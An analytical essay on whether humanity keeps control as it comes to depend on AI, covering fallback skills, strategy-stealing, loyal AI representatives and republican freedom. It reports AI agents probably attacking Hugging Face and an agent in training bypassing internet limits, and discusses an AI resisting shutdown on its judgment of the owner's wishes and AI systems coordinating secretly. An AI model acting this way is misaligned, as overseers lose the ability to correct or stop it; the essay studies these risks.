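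The thinking involved in manual flight is closer to consequential thinking than steering is, and it seems fragile, which is bad news for the dependent civilisation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When a machine does the routine work, people take over only when something goes wrong, so they get the hardest cases with the least practice. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* applies her argument to Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. The plane's sensors gave faulty speed readings, the autopilot handed control to the crew, and the plane stalled. The accident report listed the lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes.

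Aviation deliberately preserves the skill of manual flying. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the US Federal Aviation Administration tells airlines to keep pilots practised in it and alert to automation failures. Airlines can do this partly because people can still fly the planes. Practice is less useful when people could never have done the job as well as the machine.

### What a power grid would need

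A grid operator with a working off switch can always stop an AI system, but the consequences may be too harmful to accept. In December 2015, hackers took over control computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes how the companies restored power within hours by sending staff to the substations to work the equipment by hand. They could do this because their staff knew what to do and the switches could be operated manually.

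The dependent civilisation has one operator in the control room. Suppose that running a region's grid without AI would take one person at each of 200 substations and 12 at control desks, day and night. Covering each post for all 168 hours of the week, allowing for holidays and illness, takes about five people, or 1,060 in all. They could do other work in normal times, but they would have to live close enough to reach their posts in an emergency.

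They would also need equipment that doesn't depend on the AI systems or the grid, including radios with their own power, sensors that people can read directly and an up-to-date map of the network. Most power stations need outside electricity for their pumps and controls, so some must be able to start without it if the whole grid goes down. They would need spare transformers too, since a large one can take more than a year to build.

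Staff might have to rehearse every few months if their skills fade as quickly as some medical skills do. They could take over a real district on a mild spring night, when a mistake would do little damage, and practise winter emergencies on a simulator. *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes an experiment in which 15 novices either trained on a surgical simulator or had no training. Five months later, the trained group's performance on the simulator had slipped a little, but their improvement in operating on live pigs had lasted. The benefits of training on a grid simulator might last too, provided it resembles the current grid rather than the one people ran 20 years ago.

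The hardest part would be coping with a grid that has grown beyond what people can run. Suppose AI systems can safely load power lines to 95% of capacity because they react in milliseconds, while human operators have to stay at 70% to leave room for delays and mistakes. People could then deliver only

$$\frac{0.70}{0.95} \approx 0.74$$

or 74% of the power that AI systems can. This makes no difference while demand is low. After 20 years, though, factories, homes and electric cars may be using all the power the AI systems can deliver, and switching to human control would mean cutting off about a quarter of demand.

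People might accept that for a week if hospitals and water pumps stayed on, but they would be much less willing to accept it for ten years. A fallback like this gives society time to repair or replace the AI systems, but doesn't allow it to abandon them. To keep the option of abandoning them, the region would have to build about 36% more line capacity than the AI systems need and leave it idle.

Stopping one system may not be enough either. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the wider process it belongs to. If the grid's AI is off but other AI systems are still charging millions of cars and running factories, the grid's operators have to know how those systems will react.

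*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise and institutional knowledge needed to do so. A live rehearsal is one of the more convincing ways to assess this. If the managers of an AI-run power grid won't let human operators run even one district on a spring night, when demand is low, their written plan for taking over the whole grid probably isn't reliable.

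### Why OpenAI could stop

In 2026 OpenAI stopped work on some of its most advanced AI several times. The first pause followed a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the attack. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August.

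On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

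These decisions show that a leading developer can stop, at least briefly, while competing with others. But OpenAI stopped under unusually good conditions. It knew which training runs to stop and had the authority to stop them. Nobody outside the company relied on the unfinished GPT-6.1 Astra, so shelving it delayed revenue but didn't take away a service customers already had. If hospitals had spent five years building their work around the model, OpenAI would have had to consider what would happen to their patients.

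The pauses are therefore weak evidence that people could switch off the AI systems of the dependent civilisation. They are better evidence for making difficult decisions before release, when stopping is easiest. A developer that stops alone also falls behind its rivals, so being able to pause for two weeks doesn't mean it could pause for two years.

OpenAI was also slow to learn that it had a reason to stop its agents. By its own account, the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company didn't discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier. An off switch couldn't have prevented the damage done before anyone at OpenAI knew to use it.

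### Why electricity is different

No country could give up electricity without unbearable harm, since taps would run dry, hospitals would close and most food would never reach the shops. Yet few people would say that electricity has disempowered us. Farming is an older example, since eight billion people couldn't go back to hunting and gathering. If being unable to do without something meant losing control, people would have lost it thousands of years ago, when they came to depend on farming.

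One difference is that electricity doesn't make decisions. A city that depends on it can still decide where to put its streetlights, and electricity doesn't influence how the council votes. In the dependent civilisation, AI systems design the streetlights, draw up the options and advise the council on whether to keep using AI. The comparison with electricity works fairly well for an AI system that calculates the load on a bridge somebody else has chosen, but badly for one that decides which bridge to build.

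Another difference is that people run the electricity supply, and they need things from their customers. If a town's only power station belonged to a hostile neighbour, the town's dependence would look like disempowerment, even though the electricity was the same as before. The town would need a second supplier or an enforceable contract, but it wouldn't have to learn to live without electricity.

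Electricity therefore shows that the rule is too strict if it requires people to be able to manage without AI in every case. The rule is also too lenient in other ways. Suppose the national assembly employs enough budget experts to take over from the AI systems immediately. The AI-written budget contains subsidies that the members would reject if they understood them, but nobody notices, so the assembly never asks the experts to take over. The assembly could take back the budget at any time, but it still isn't deciding what is in it.

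Taking back a task also doesn't undo what AI systems have already done. If a board of doctors relied on AI systems to approve a drug that killed patients, it can't bring those patients back by no longer using the systems. People therefore need to check some delegated decisions carefully before they take effect, even when the delegation would be easy to end.

For most work, changing the rules and changing suppliers would give people most of the control they need, if both worked. A fallback without AI is worth keeping where all the AI systems might fail together, and where even a short failure would kill people, as it would with water, power and emergency medicine. The case for a fallback is stronger with AI than with other technologies because AI failures can be harder to see. People notice a power cut within seconds, but a bad policy for teaching children to read could go unnoticed for 30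 years, and by then three-quarters of the people who once did the work without AI would have retired.

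## Whether AI representatives keep people in control

People who depend on AI for most consequential thinking might keep control if each citizen had an AI system that worked only for them and understood power grids, drugs and budgets as well as any other AI system did. This might be true even if the citizens didn't understand these things and couldn't take the work back. Similarly, someone facing a lawsuit doesn't need to know any law if her lawyer is as good as her opponent's. She depends on him completely, but this makes her stronger because he works for her.

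### Copying what works

Paul Christiano (2019) gives a precise version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can use a matching strategy to gain about as much *flexible influence*. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

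Suppose an unaligned AI system has the goal of covering a desert with computers, and calculates that buying lithium mines is the best way to pay for them. People can have an aligned AI system buy similar mines and put the profits in their account. They don't have to understand the investment or know yet how they will spend the money.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then "steal" the strategy by using it herself.

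Christiano imagines that people control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does, all 100 parties have the same prospects. Their shares of influence over the future add up to 1, so each party's expected share $s$ is given by

$$100s = 1$$

and people together can expect $99s$, or 99%. He takes this argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved results of this kind only for restricted classes of games.

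The calculation doesn't depend on how much of the thinking people do. They could do none of it and still expect to keep their 99%, so this is probably the strongest argument that people can depend totally on AI and stay in control. They might even keep more than 99%, since a large majority can sometimes stop a minority instead of copying it.

Citizens of the dependent civilisation legally own everything. In this argument, however, a mine counts as theirs only if the AI system managing it serves them. If a third of the systems secretly had other aims, people would start with about 67% rather than 99%.

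### Eleven ways that copying could fail

Christiano treats the assumption as a good enough approximation to reason from, though he doesn't think it is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers alignment failure the most important. If every highly capable AI system ended up trying to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips.

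People's values can also change over generations. A 16th-century nobleman with firm views about how people should live today had no reliable way to make them live that way. Christiano worries less about this, because our own values exist only as a result of earlier generations giving way to later ones. He would be more concerned if genetic engineering changed what people want. Institutions can also develop their own aims. If large organisations work much better when they pursue short-term targets, the ones that do so may outgrow the others even if their members care about something else. In 2019 Christiano thought institutions were still considerably weaker than people in this respect.

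Some failures arise because an aligned AI system has people to protect. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague, and people can't make the same threat in return (although machines depend on fragile infrastructure). A rival can also attack an aligned system by changing its owner's mind. If the system does whatever Maria wants, a rival who persuades her gains as much as one who captures the system. She could protect herself by speaking to people only under controlled conditions, but few people would want to live like that.

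People may also accept a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, more readily than a subtle set of values. If so, the ideology's supporters can use persuasion in a way that others can't copy. The British persuasion experiments didn't test whether simple ideologies have this advantage.

A minority might also gain by making threats. An AI with 1% of the world's resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. If people believed it and gave in, their share would fall from 99% to 50%. They couldn't usefully make the same threat, because they would lose far more by carrying it out. Similarly, an AI willing to risk ruin could use fast, dangerous methods that careful people would avoid. Christiano thinks this risk-taking is a smaller problem than threats, because killing everyone deliberately seems much easier than doing it by accident.

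Unaligned AI systems might also find it easier to work together. If they can state exactly what they want, they could agree on a compromise and pursue it as one large coalition, while the 99 human groups argue about how to govern a joint project. Christiano also considers the stranger possibility that we live in a computer simulation. He isn't sure what strategies would make sense in that case, but sees no obvious reason why people couldn't copy them.

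The remaining failure is that people want things besides influence, such as holidays and good food. Suppose the AI devotes all its resources to gaining influence and people devote a tenth of theirs. People's share is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 99}{0.1 \times 99 + 1} \approx 0.91$$

so the AI's share rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano considers this a one-time loss, which is correct if people set aside a tenth of their wealth and never touch it or the income from it. Suppose instead that everyone earns 5% a year, the AI reinvests all of it, and people reinvest a tenth and live on the rest. The AI's wealth grows by 5% a year and people's by 0.5%, so after $t$ years people's share is

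$$\frac{99 \times 1.005^{t}}{99 \times 1.005^{t} + 1.05^{t}}$$

This falls to half after about 105 years. Good advisers would foresee this from the start. They could recommend saving more, or taxing those who save the most, but people would have to take the advice. Christiano mentions such a tax as a way for a majority to recover what it has lost.

### Clients who make mistakes

In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai saw a basic conflict between an AI system being competitive and being *corrigible*, which means cooperating when people try to correct it or switch it off. Wei Dai argued that users will make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid. A system that goes along with those mistakes will do badly against unaligned competitors, which can also exploit the mistakes, while a system that corrects them may have to act against its user's wishes.

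Christiano replied that users can give much more general instructions. A user would tell her AI system to make her money and keep her in control of the money, rather than to start a car company, and the system would do what she would want on reflection. This avoids many mistakes about how to achieve a goal. But Wei Dai pointed out that a system might wrongly conclude that its owner would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and then resist when she tried to turn it off.

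Christiano thought that even "remaining in control" has to be defined as the user would define it on reflection, because she may not be able to tell whether she is in control. He expected that when a well-calibrated system departed from her wishes, it would be right on average. That expectation is reasonable if people know the system is well calibrated, but an off switch is most useful when they don't know this.

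In a 2025 discussion of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested a "law of conservation of wisdom", by which an AI system that only satisfies people's preferences can't supply wisdom they lack. As president of Venezuela, Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls. They would have warned him against the controls, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen, and he could have ignored an AI adviser just as easily. People who want to believe something can also use AI to find better arguments for it, or avoid any system known to change the minds of people like them.

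Byrnes also considered the optimistic answer that an AI system serves a person badly if it lets her end up miserable or dead, since she presumably didn't want that. Designers could make the system give her wish to survive more weight than her wish to avoid bad news. But then the designers would be deciding which of her wishes count, and so supplying the wisdom themselves. Byrnes added that a system which deliberately makes people wiser is manipulating them, so its designers would have to get it right the first time.

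Kulveit agreed that the problem is serious. He thought that reasoning from people's conflicting wishes could lead to almost any conclusion, including terrible ones, although he granted that existing AI models are sometimes surprisingly sensible when they do this.

AI advisers can warn people without overriding them, though. An adviser could tell people that their share of influence will halve in 105 years and ask what they want to do about it. This helps only those who listen. Another participant in the discussion argued that the rest would lose influence but that humanity would not lose all of it. If only one person in a hundred listened, people might end up with a hundredth of the influence they could have had.

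### When the adviser is part of the person

Another defence of dependence is that an AI system could be part of its user's own mind. People don't usually say that someone depends on her memory in the way she depends on a lawyer. In the debate over gradual disempowerment, one participant compared using a corrigible AI system to walking on prosthetic legs rather than being carried by someone else.

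The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the general case in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes. Another character, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They see no good reason to deny that a process outside the head is thinking if we would readily call it thinking inside the head.

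In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers don't count every book a person owns as part of her mind. Otto's notebook has four features that help it count as part of his mind, and an AI system that a company owns and updates has some of them.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | A company's AI system |
|---|---|---|
| He uses it constantly | Yes | Yes, unless the company closes his account or raises the price |
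| He can easily get information from it | Yes | Usually, unless the service fails or the company restricts a subject |
| He accepts the information automatically | Yes | Often, whether or not the system deserves it |
| He consciously endorsed the information in the past | Yes, when he wrote it down | Mostly not, because the system produces new answers and an update can change them overnight |

Clark and Chalmers weren't sure the last feature was necessary, since people may acquire some ordinary beliefs without consciously endorsing them. If it isn't necessary, a company's AI system could be part of a user's mind. But an update that changed its answers would then resemble rewriting Otto's notebook while he slept. They also suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

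Even if Otto and his AI system form one extended mind, that mind still depends on the company that supplies the system. Otto would have more control if he could keep an old version, refuse updates and move his records to another supplier.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that AI continues this. He cites a study that found human Go players made more novel moves after AI surpassed them, and not only by copying the AI. He also thinks people will have to get better at judging when to trust these systems.

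The Go players were still choosing their own moves, but in the dependent civilisation an AI system may design a bridge without any involvement from the assembly members who ordered it. They may never look at the design, so it is hard to see it as part of their thinking. The idea of the extended mind seems to fit an adviser that someone uses all day better than it fits the systems that run the grid.

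### Whom the advisers work for

Ownership of the systems was also central to a 2025 exchange on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that gradual disempowerment would happen if people could easily align each AI system with the person or organisation using it. He expected people to ask their AI systems what a proposed way of running a company or government would lead to, and to choose something else if the answer was that people would lose all power.

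Greenblatt didn't think this required people to be generous or cooperate. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their own power, so they would have selfish reasons to ask. He had no objection to AI systems making all the decisions if people still controlled how to spend the profits.

Kulveit replied that firms, governments and other organisations, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI systems, and that these organisations serve people less well than they appear to. He thought that even chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they nominally lead, usually without noticing. A state-supervised AI system might admit that a user was losing power and that only major government reform could prevent it, but refuse to help with the reform because its overseers wouldn't allow it.

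Suppose the dependent civilisation's health service has an AI system aligned with its official mission of treating as many patients as possible. A patient asks how to bring back home visits. The system could answer honestly that visits would reduce the number of patients treated, and decline to help her campaign for them. It would be well aligned with the health service without representing the patient.

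Greenblatt answered that the people running an organisation would usually be too careful to hand control of it to an AI system that served the organisation's mission instead of them. Some might deceive others to gain power, but he found it hard to believe that very powerful people would not ask for advice until their own organisations had deceived them.

This is convincing for a founder who owns most of a company, but less so for someone whose pension holds tiny stakes in a thousand companies. She has little to gain from investigating any of them and can't change their policies alone. Her AI system could investigate them for almost nothing and vote with millions of others, which would help a great deal. But the pension fund may hold the votes, and its AI system may work for the fund rather than for her.

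Another critic of the paper thought people would probably keep control if AI systems didn't lie egregiously, the law didn't give them strong property rights before people knew the systems were aligned, and no war threatened to destroy humanity. One of the paper's co-authors mostly agreed, but expected the condition about AI rights to fail first. With strong property rights, AI systems could own the profits that Greenblatt expected people to control.

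### The price of staying in charge

A defender of the paper proposed a simple model in which two teams of people and AI systems compete, and the one with more power after a week survives. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its human members must stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first team would win and that its human members would lose power.

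Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive, and whether staying in charge would mean a one-time loss for the second team or an ongoing one. Suppose the teams start equal and the second team loses 10% of its resources once by staying in charge. If both then grow equally fast, its share of the total stays at 47%. If it instead keeps its starting resources but grows by 9% a year while its rival grows by 10%, its share falls to 29% after 100 years and about 9% after 250.

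Researchers call this kind of burden an *alignment tax*. The tax could be permanent if AI systems lost time waiting for people to approve every decision. It might be closer to a one-time tax if people did expensive research to align AI systems and then let them work freely. Greenblatt's version of control therefore has a lower tax than one in which people check every important decision, but it depends more on that research having succeeded.

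Duvenaud, a computer scientist and another of the paper's co-authors, argued that even perfectly aligned personal representatives might not be enough. He imagined several local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, but they might also rush to make binding commitments before the others could. Governments with weaker diplomats might refuse any complicated deal, fearing it would eventually leave them powerless.

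Duvenaud isn't certain that this would happen. He thinks it depends on whether cooperation problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Better advisers could find deals that people would miss and help verify them, but they could also find new ways to cheat. Even a completely loyal diplomat can leave its client worse off, because the other side has one too.

He also compares people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely defend their interests, but other people and organisations care only about their own growth. The representatives can't always make as much money as these competitors, so they become few and weak. Companies and governments keep bidding for the land or taxing it. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell their land, and paying rent then bankrupts them.

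The monkeys lose the forest because their representatives earn less than everyone else. The analogy shows how a small but permanent disadvantage could ruin clients even when their advisers are completely loyal. Representatives who were as good at making money as everyone else could copy the companies' strategies and keep the monkeys' share of the wealth, so the analogy doesn't show that they would fail.

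### People without a representative

*Strategy-stealing* is about humanity's total share. If people keep 99% of all influence, that 99% could belong to everyone or to ten people. Groups also gain from copying strategies in proportion to what they already have, so copying tends to preserve inequality. Someone with 1% of the world's resources can copy a strategy that needs 1% of them, but someone with no savings has nothing to invest, however good her adviser is.

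Greenblatt defended a similarly limited claim when another participant pressed him, arguing that if AI systems are aligned, some people could keep control and could cheaply keep everyone else alive. He put the current cost of feeding everyone at around 1% of world output. The other participant objected that today's standard of living costs far more than food, although providing it to everyone would take only 0.1% of output in an economy a thousand times larger. But if a few people choose to pay for this, everyone else would live comfortably but have no control.

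The forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* concludes that the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. Its author knows of no version that avoids both and is as plausible as the risks from power-seeking AI or AI-assisted coups. A version with partly misaligned systems that don't seek power seemed to the author distinct enough to merit some consideration.

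This is a good reason to doubt that every human would lose power while all AI systems stayed loyal to their users. It is less reassuring for most citizens of the dependent civilisation, who might still have no say if a few people held power. To have a say, they would need their own AI representatives, and votes or property that other people have to respect.

A government could provide a free AI representative for everyone, as some governments provide lawyers for defendants who can't afford them. Public defenders regularly argue against the state that pays them, but courts and professional rules protect their independence. An AI representative would need similar protection, because a government that chose its supplier and approved its updates could stop it from warning citizens about the government.

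## Living well under a power that cannot be removed

Suppose every citizen of the dependent civilisation gets a free AI representative that nobody can turn against its owner. The AI systems that run the hospitals, the grid and the budget serve people extremely well and always will. But people can't dismiss these systems, even if every voter wants them gone.

These people still influence a great deal. If they ask for home visits by doctors, they get them because they asked. Judged by what would happen if they tried, they have plenty of power over bridges and budgets but none over who runs the country. They keep this power only as long as the AI systems let them. So they have lost control of one decision, but all their other decisions depend on it. Whether that is bad is a separate question, which philosophers were arguing about long before AI.

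### The slave of a kindly master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit told the online magazine Persuasion that the Romans pictured this situation as a slave with a kind master. The master lets the slave do whatever he likes. But the slave can act only with the master's permission, and the Romans thought having a master was enough to make someone unfree.

As Pettit explains in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), one agent *interferes* with another's choice by removing an option, penalising it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent *dominates* people if it could interfere in their choices more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. On this view, freedom is *non-domination*. An employer who could fire her workers for their political opinions dominates them even if she always lets them say what they like.

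Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. He thinks protection of these liberties can be imperfect as long as people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which he calls the eyeball test.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this theory to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Sparrow starts from a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that computers might, if we were lucky, keep us as pets, and argues that the pets of kind owners are still pets. A government can interfere in citizens' lives without dominating them only if it has to justify itself to them and they can stop it when they aren't convinced. Their ultimate check is to overthrow it. People couldn't overthrow a superintelligent AI, so it would dominate them however friendly it was. Sparrow concludes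 that we have strong reason to halt research that might produce one.

His argument is weakest where "always will" means that the AI *couldn't* turn on people. Sparrow accepts that people might stay free if the AI were designed so that it could not even want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, or that it would count as a genuine agent. Pettit's earlier work also leaves room for this case. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, notes that Pettit accepted an internal restraint if it was disabling, as a phobia is. By that standard, a master who is psychologically incapable of giving orders may not dominate his slave, though one who merely chooses never to give them still does.

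Under such a design, nobody could correct the AI if it were slightly wrong about what was good for people.

### Contesting, dismissing and switching

Pettit meant his remedies for states, but most also apply to AI systems. He distinguishes three powers that a state can use to dominate its citizens.

| Power | How AI systems might have it | Pettit's remedy for states |
|---|---|---|
| To keep people in | They run every place where people could live | A constitutional right to leave |
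| To single people out | They cut off their critics first in a power shortage | General and stable laws, with independent courts |
| To choose the general rules | They set the budget as they think best | Elections, and challenges in the courts, the media and the streets |

These remedies don't require everyone to get their way. Pettit asks whether people have good reason to think a decision that went against them was just bad luck. A family whose street loses electricity in a shortage may be angry, but if the rules would have chosen their street no matter who lived there, the decision doesn't show that they are at the mercy of a hostile power.

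Under the remedies, citizens of the dependent civilisation could challenge an AI system's decisions before a body the system had to obey, and voters could replace the system. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that reforms like these may not work against a superintelligent AI. Central banks can be independent without dominating people partly because legislators can change their mandates, and sometimes do. If an AI system dominates people because it is so much more capable than they are, redesigning the institutions around it doesn't remove the cause.

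The gap in ability between people and AI weakens people's power to contest an AI system's decisions more than their power to dismiss the system. People have to find something wrong with a grid plan to contest it, but they can dismiss the AI system that wrote it just because they no longer want it, as a patient can leave a surgeon without knowing any surgery. The gap rules out dismissal only if the system would use its greater ability to avoid being removed.

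Several independent providers would help, because people could turn to one for help removing another. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines a bleaker case, in which superintelligent AI systems don't care about people and are too strong for people to punish, but have to compete for what people produce. The dependent civilisation couldn't rely much on such competition, since its people produce little that AI systems need, so it would need providers willing to help remove each other.

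### Could some group always dominate?

Simpson argues that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could control him by acting together. All three are benevolent, so none tries. Simpson says the slave is still unfree because he depends on their goodwill, just as he would with one kind master. But everyone lives among people who could join forces against them. Citizens strong enough to control their government are also strong enough to crush any individual citizen. If other people's goodwill can't make us free, nothing can, so Simpson concludes that freedom has to rest partly on civic virtue.

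If the three masters are AI providers, and any two of them together could seize the grid, Simpson's argument implies that people are no freer than they would be under one provider.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that a group that *might* become able to interfere doesn't yet have the power to interfere. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her, and two of them may want to. But neither knows that the other wants to, they have no plan, and it would be risky to ask around. Lovett and Pettit say these two don't dominate her. They contrast her with a black customer entering a café full of white customers in the American South in the early 20th century. If all the white customers knew that the others would help throw him out, they dominated him even if they let him drink his coffee.

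This reply works less well for AI providers than for joggers. Two copies of the same model may be able to predict each other's answers and could agree on a plan in seconds, which makes them more like the customers in the café than the neighbours in the park. Independent providers would therefore protect people only if their systems were really different and had trouble coordinating in secret. It isn't clear how much trouble would be enough. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2023) thinks that freedom of Pettit's kind may be possible, but that its standard of protection is too vague for us to be sure.

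Simpson briefly mentions a solution that suits this subject better than it suits his own. He says that machines, unlike people, might one day protect people without intending to. A mechanical switch that cut the power to a data centre after a lost referendum would not depend on anyone's goodwill, at least as long as nobody tampered with it.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny also thinks that Pettit's theory makes domination inescapable, but his main objection is that it misidentifies what is wrong with having a master. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks the wrong lies in being another person's inferior. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. Pettit objects that Kolodny's account implies enough goodwill from Torvald would solve Nora's problem, even if the law stayed the same.

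Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can be someone's superior in the relevant sense, and that ranking a person below a collective body such as a state is a kind of category mistake. If the same is true of machines, people living under an irremovable AI system that no human controls have no complaint about having a superior, while people living under one that obeys ten human owners have a very serious one. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that aligned AI could give a few people this unparalleled power. Kolodny's theory explains why rule by the ten seems insulting, but not what humanity would lose if the ten also lost control.

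### Power that nobody holds

Pettit's theory has a gap of its own, because it requires an agent that dominates. He counts something as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them. An AI system that balances a power grid probably qualifies. But he says an agent must also be aware of its power to dominate anyone. A system that could defy its operator but had no representation of that fact would not dominate anyone, although it would be just as hard for the operator to remove.

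The gap is wider when no single system is in charge. Suppose thousands of AI systems each run one firm, as their owners asked. Every owner would like to employ people again, but any firm that did would go bankrupt, like the hammer maker whose competitor buys robots. The economy as a whole has no goal or awareness, so it isn't an agent.

Lovett and Pettit say that social structures dominate people only in a derived sense, by helping one party dominate another. Employers who refused to hire women, for example, made wives more dependent on their husbands. In the economy of AI-run firms, there may be nobody in the husband's position. People could lose nearly all their influence over the economy without anyone gaining the power to interfere with them at will.

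Either domination or disempowerment can therefore occur without the other. The contented citizens with the irremovable AI systems may live under domination while getting almost everything they ask for. The owners of the automated firms may have no master and still be unable to change anything important. Pettit would let them complain to the state, as a bystander that could put things right, but complaining helps only if the state is able to do so.

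### Life in the Culture

The best-known fictional society of this kind is the Culture, in the novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. Its people are rich and healthy, and can leave if they like. They live mostly on huge ships and on rings in space called Orbitals. AI systems called Minds run both. According to *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* in The New Atlantis, tens of billions of people may live on one Orbital, where a single Mind controls every function and monitors everyone to make sure they are content.

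Banks defended this society in his 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*. He said that it began as an alliance of ships and habitats that needed each other's support to stay independent of states and companies. He thought that life in space would favour freedom, because the inhabitants of a self-sufficient habitat can leave a government they dislike. The Culture holds referendums on public questions, in which each human and machine has one vote.

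The right to leave is a protection, and the dependent civilisation might not have it if AI systems ran the whole world. But Banks's argument applies better to the Minds than to the humans. The Orbital may be self-sufficient, but its residents depend on the Mind for everything that keeps them alive. Those who leave usually move somewhere run by another Mind.

It is also hard to tell how much the votes matter. *The Culture*, an encyclopedia article, notes that some of Banks's characters wonder whether the democracy is partly a sham that the Minds subtly steer. People rarely appear in high-level decisions, apart from a vote on a war and a few humans with exceptional judgment. The Minds have a strong taboo against reading people's thoughts without permission, and in one novel they shun a ship that breaks it. But other Minds enforce the taboo, which for Pettit would leave people depending on the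 goodwill of several masters rather than one.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a different objection in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). He thought the Minds were the problem with the Culture, much as the all-powerful lion Aslan is a problem for the Narnia stories. When someone so much more capable is present, the human characters' efforts hardly affect the outcome. Yudkowsky didn't want humans to become minor characters in their own story, and preferred a future in which the first powerful AI was not a person.

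This complaint would still apply if people could dismiss the Minds. Residents of an Orbital who could vote their Mind out every week might still have nothing important to do. Conversely, a prisoner writing a great novel has purpose but little power.

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) examines how much purpose people could have if technology had solved all their practical problems. Besides losing paid work, people might have no practical need to exercise, shop or even bring up their own children, because a pill or a machine could get a better result. Bostrom thinks people could still set themselves artificial goals, as they do in games. Some efforts would also stay necessary because of what other people want. For example, a woman might want her brother to sing at her wedding, and a machine couldn't replace him even if it had a better voice.

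These purposes may be enough for a good life. Most people today don't cure diseases or design power grids, and many get their sense of purpose from families and friends. Yudkowsky's worry applies more strongly to humanity as a whole, since nobody's efforts would have much effect on its future. People who miss having that effect could ask the AI systems to leave some problems unsolved, but somebody with a painful disease may not want to wait for human researchers to find a cure.

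### Handing over control on purpose

People might give up control deliberately, knowing all of this. Suppose 95% of adults vote, after ten years of honest debate, to let AI systems govern permanently. Forbidding the handover seems disrespectful of their self-government, even though the handover would end it.

John Stuart Mill considered the individual version of this problem in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should normally leave people alone in matters that concern only themselves, but should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. We respect a person's choices for the sake of his freedom, and this choice gives up all his future freedom. Mill concluded that a principle of freedom can't require that people be free to give up their freedom. He was also wary of other irrevocable promises.

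People make other irreversible choices, such as having children, that close off some options but leave them able to choose among the rest. Similarly, when Scotland joined England in 1707, it gave up its own parliament but got seats in a shared one. A permanent handover to AI systems that nobody can dismiss is closer to Mill's case.

People who hand over power temporarily or conditionally are not necessarily dominated. In an example that Simpson takes from Pettit's theory, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and asks her to return it only after 24 hours' notice. If he asks for a drink without giving notice and she refuses, she doesn't dominate him, because she is following his terms. She would dominate him if she decided to keep the key for a week for his own good. A civilisation could similarly let AI systems run its government and require two votes,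 a year apart, to take back control. Its citizens would still govern themselves while delegating a great deal, provided that the systems would comply after the second vote.

The 5% who voted against an irrevocable handover never agreed to it, and neither did anyone born later. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults who make a law will be dead after about 19 years, and thought laws should expire by then. Even if that limit is too strict, one vote can't express the consent of people who live 200 years later.

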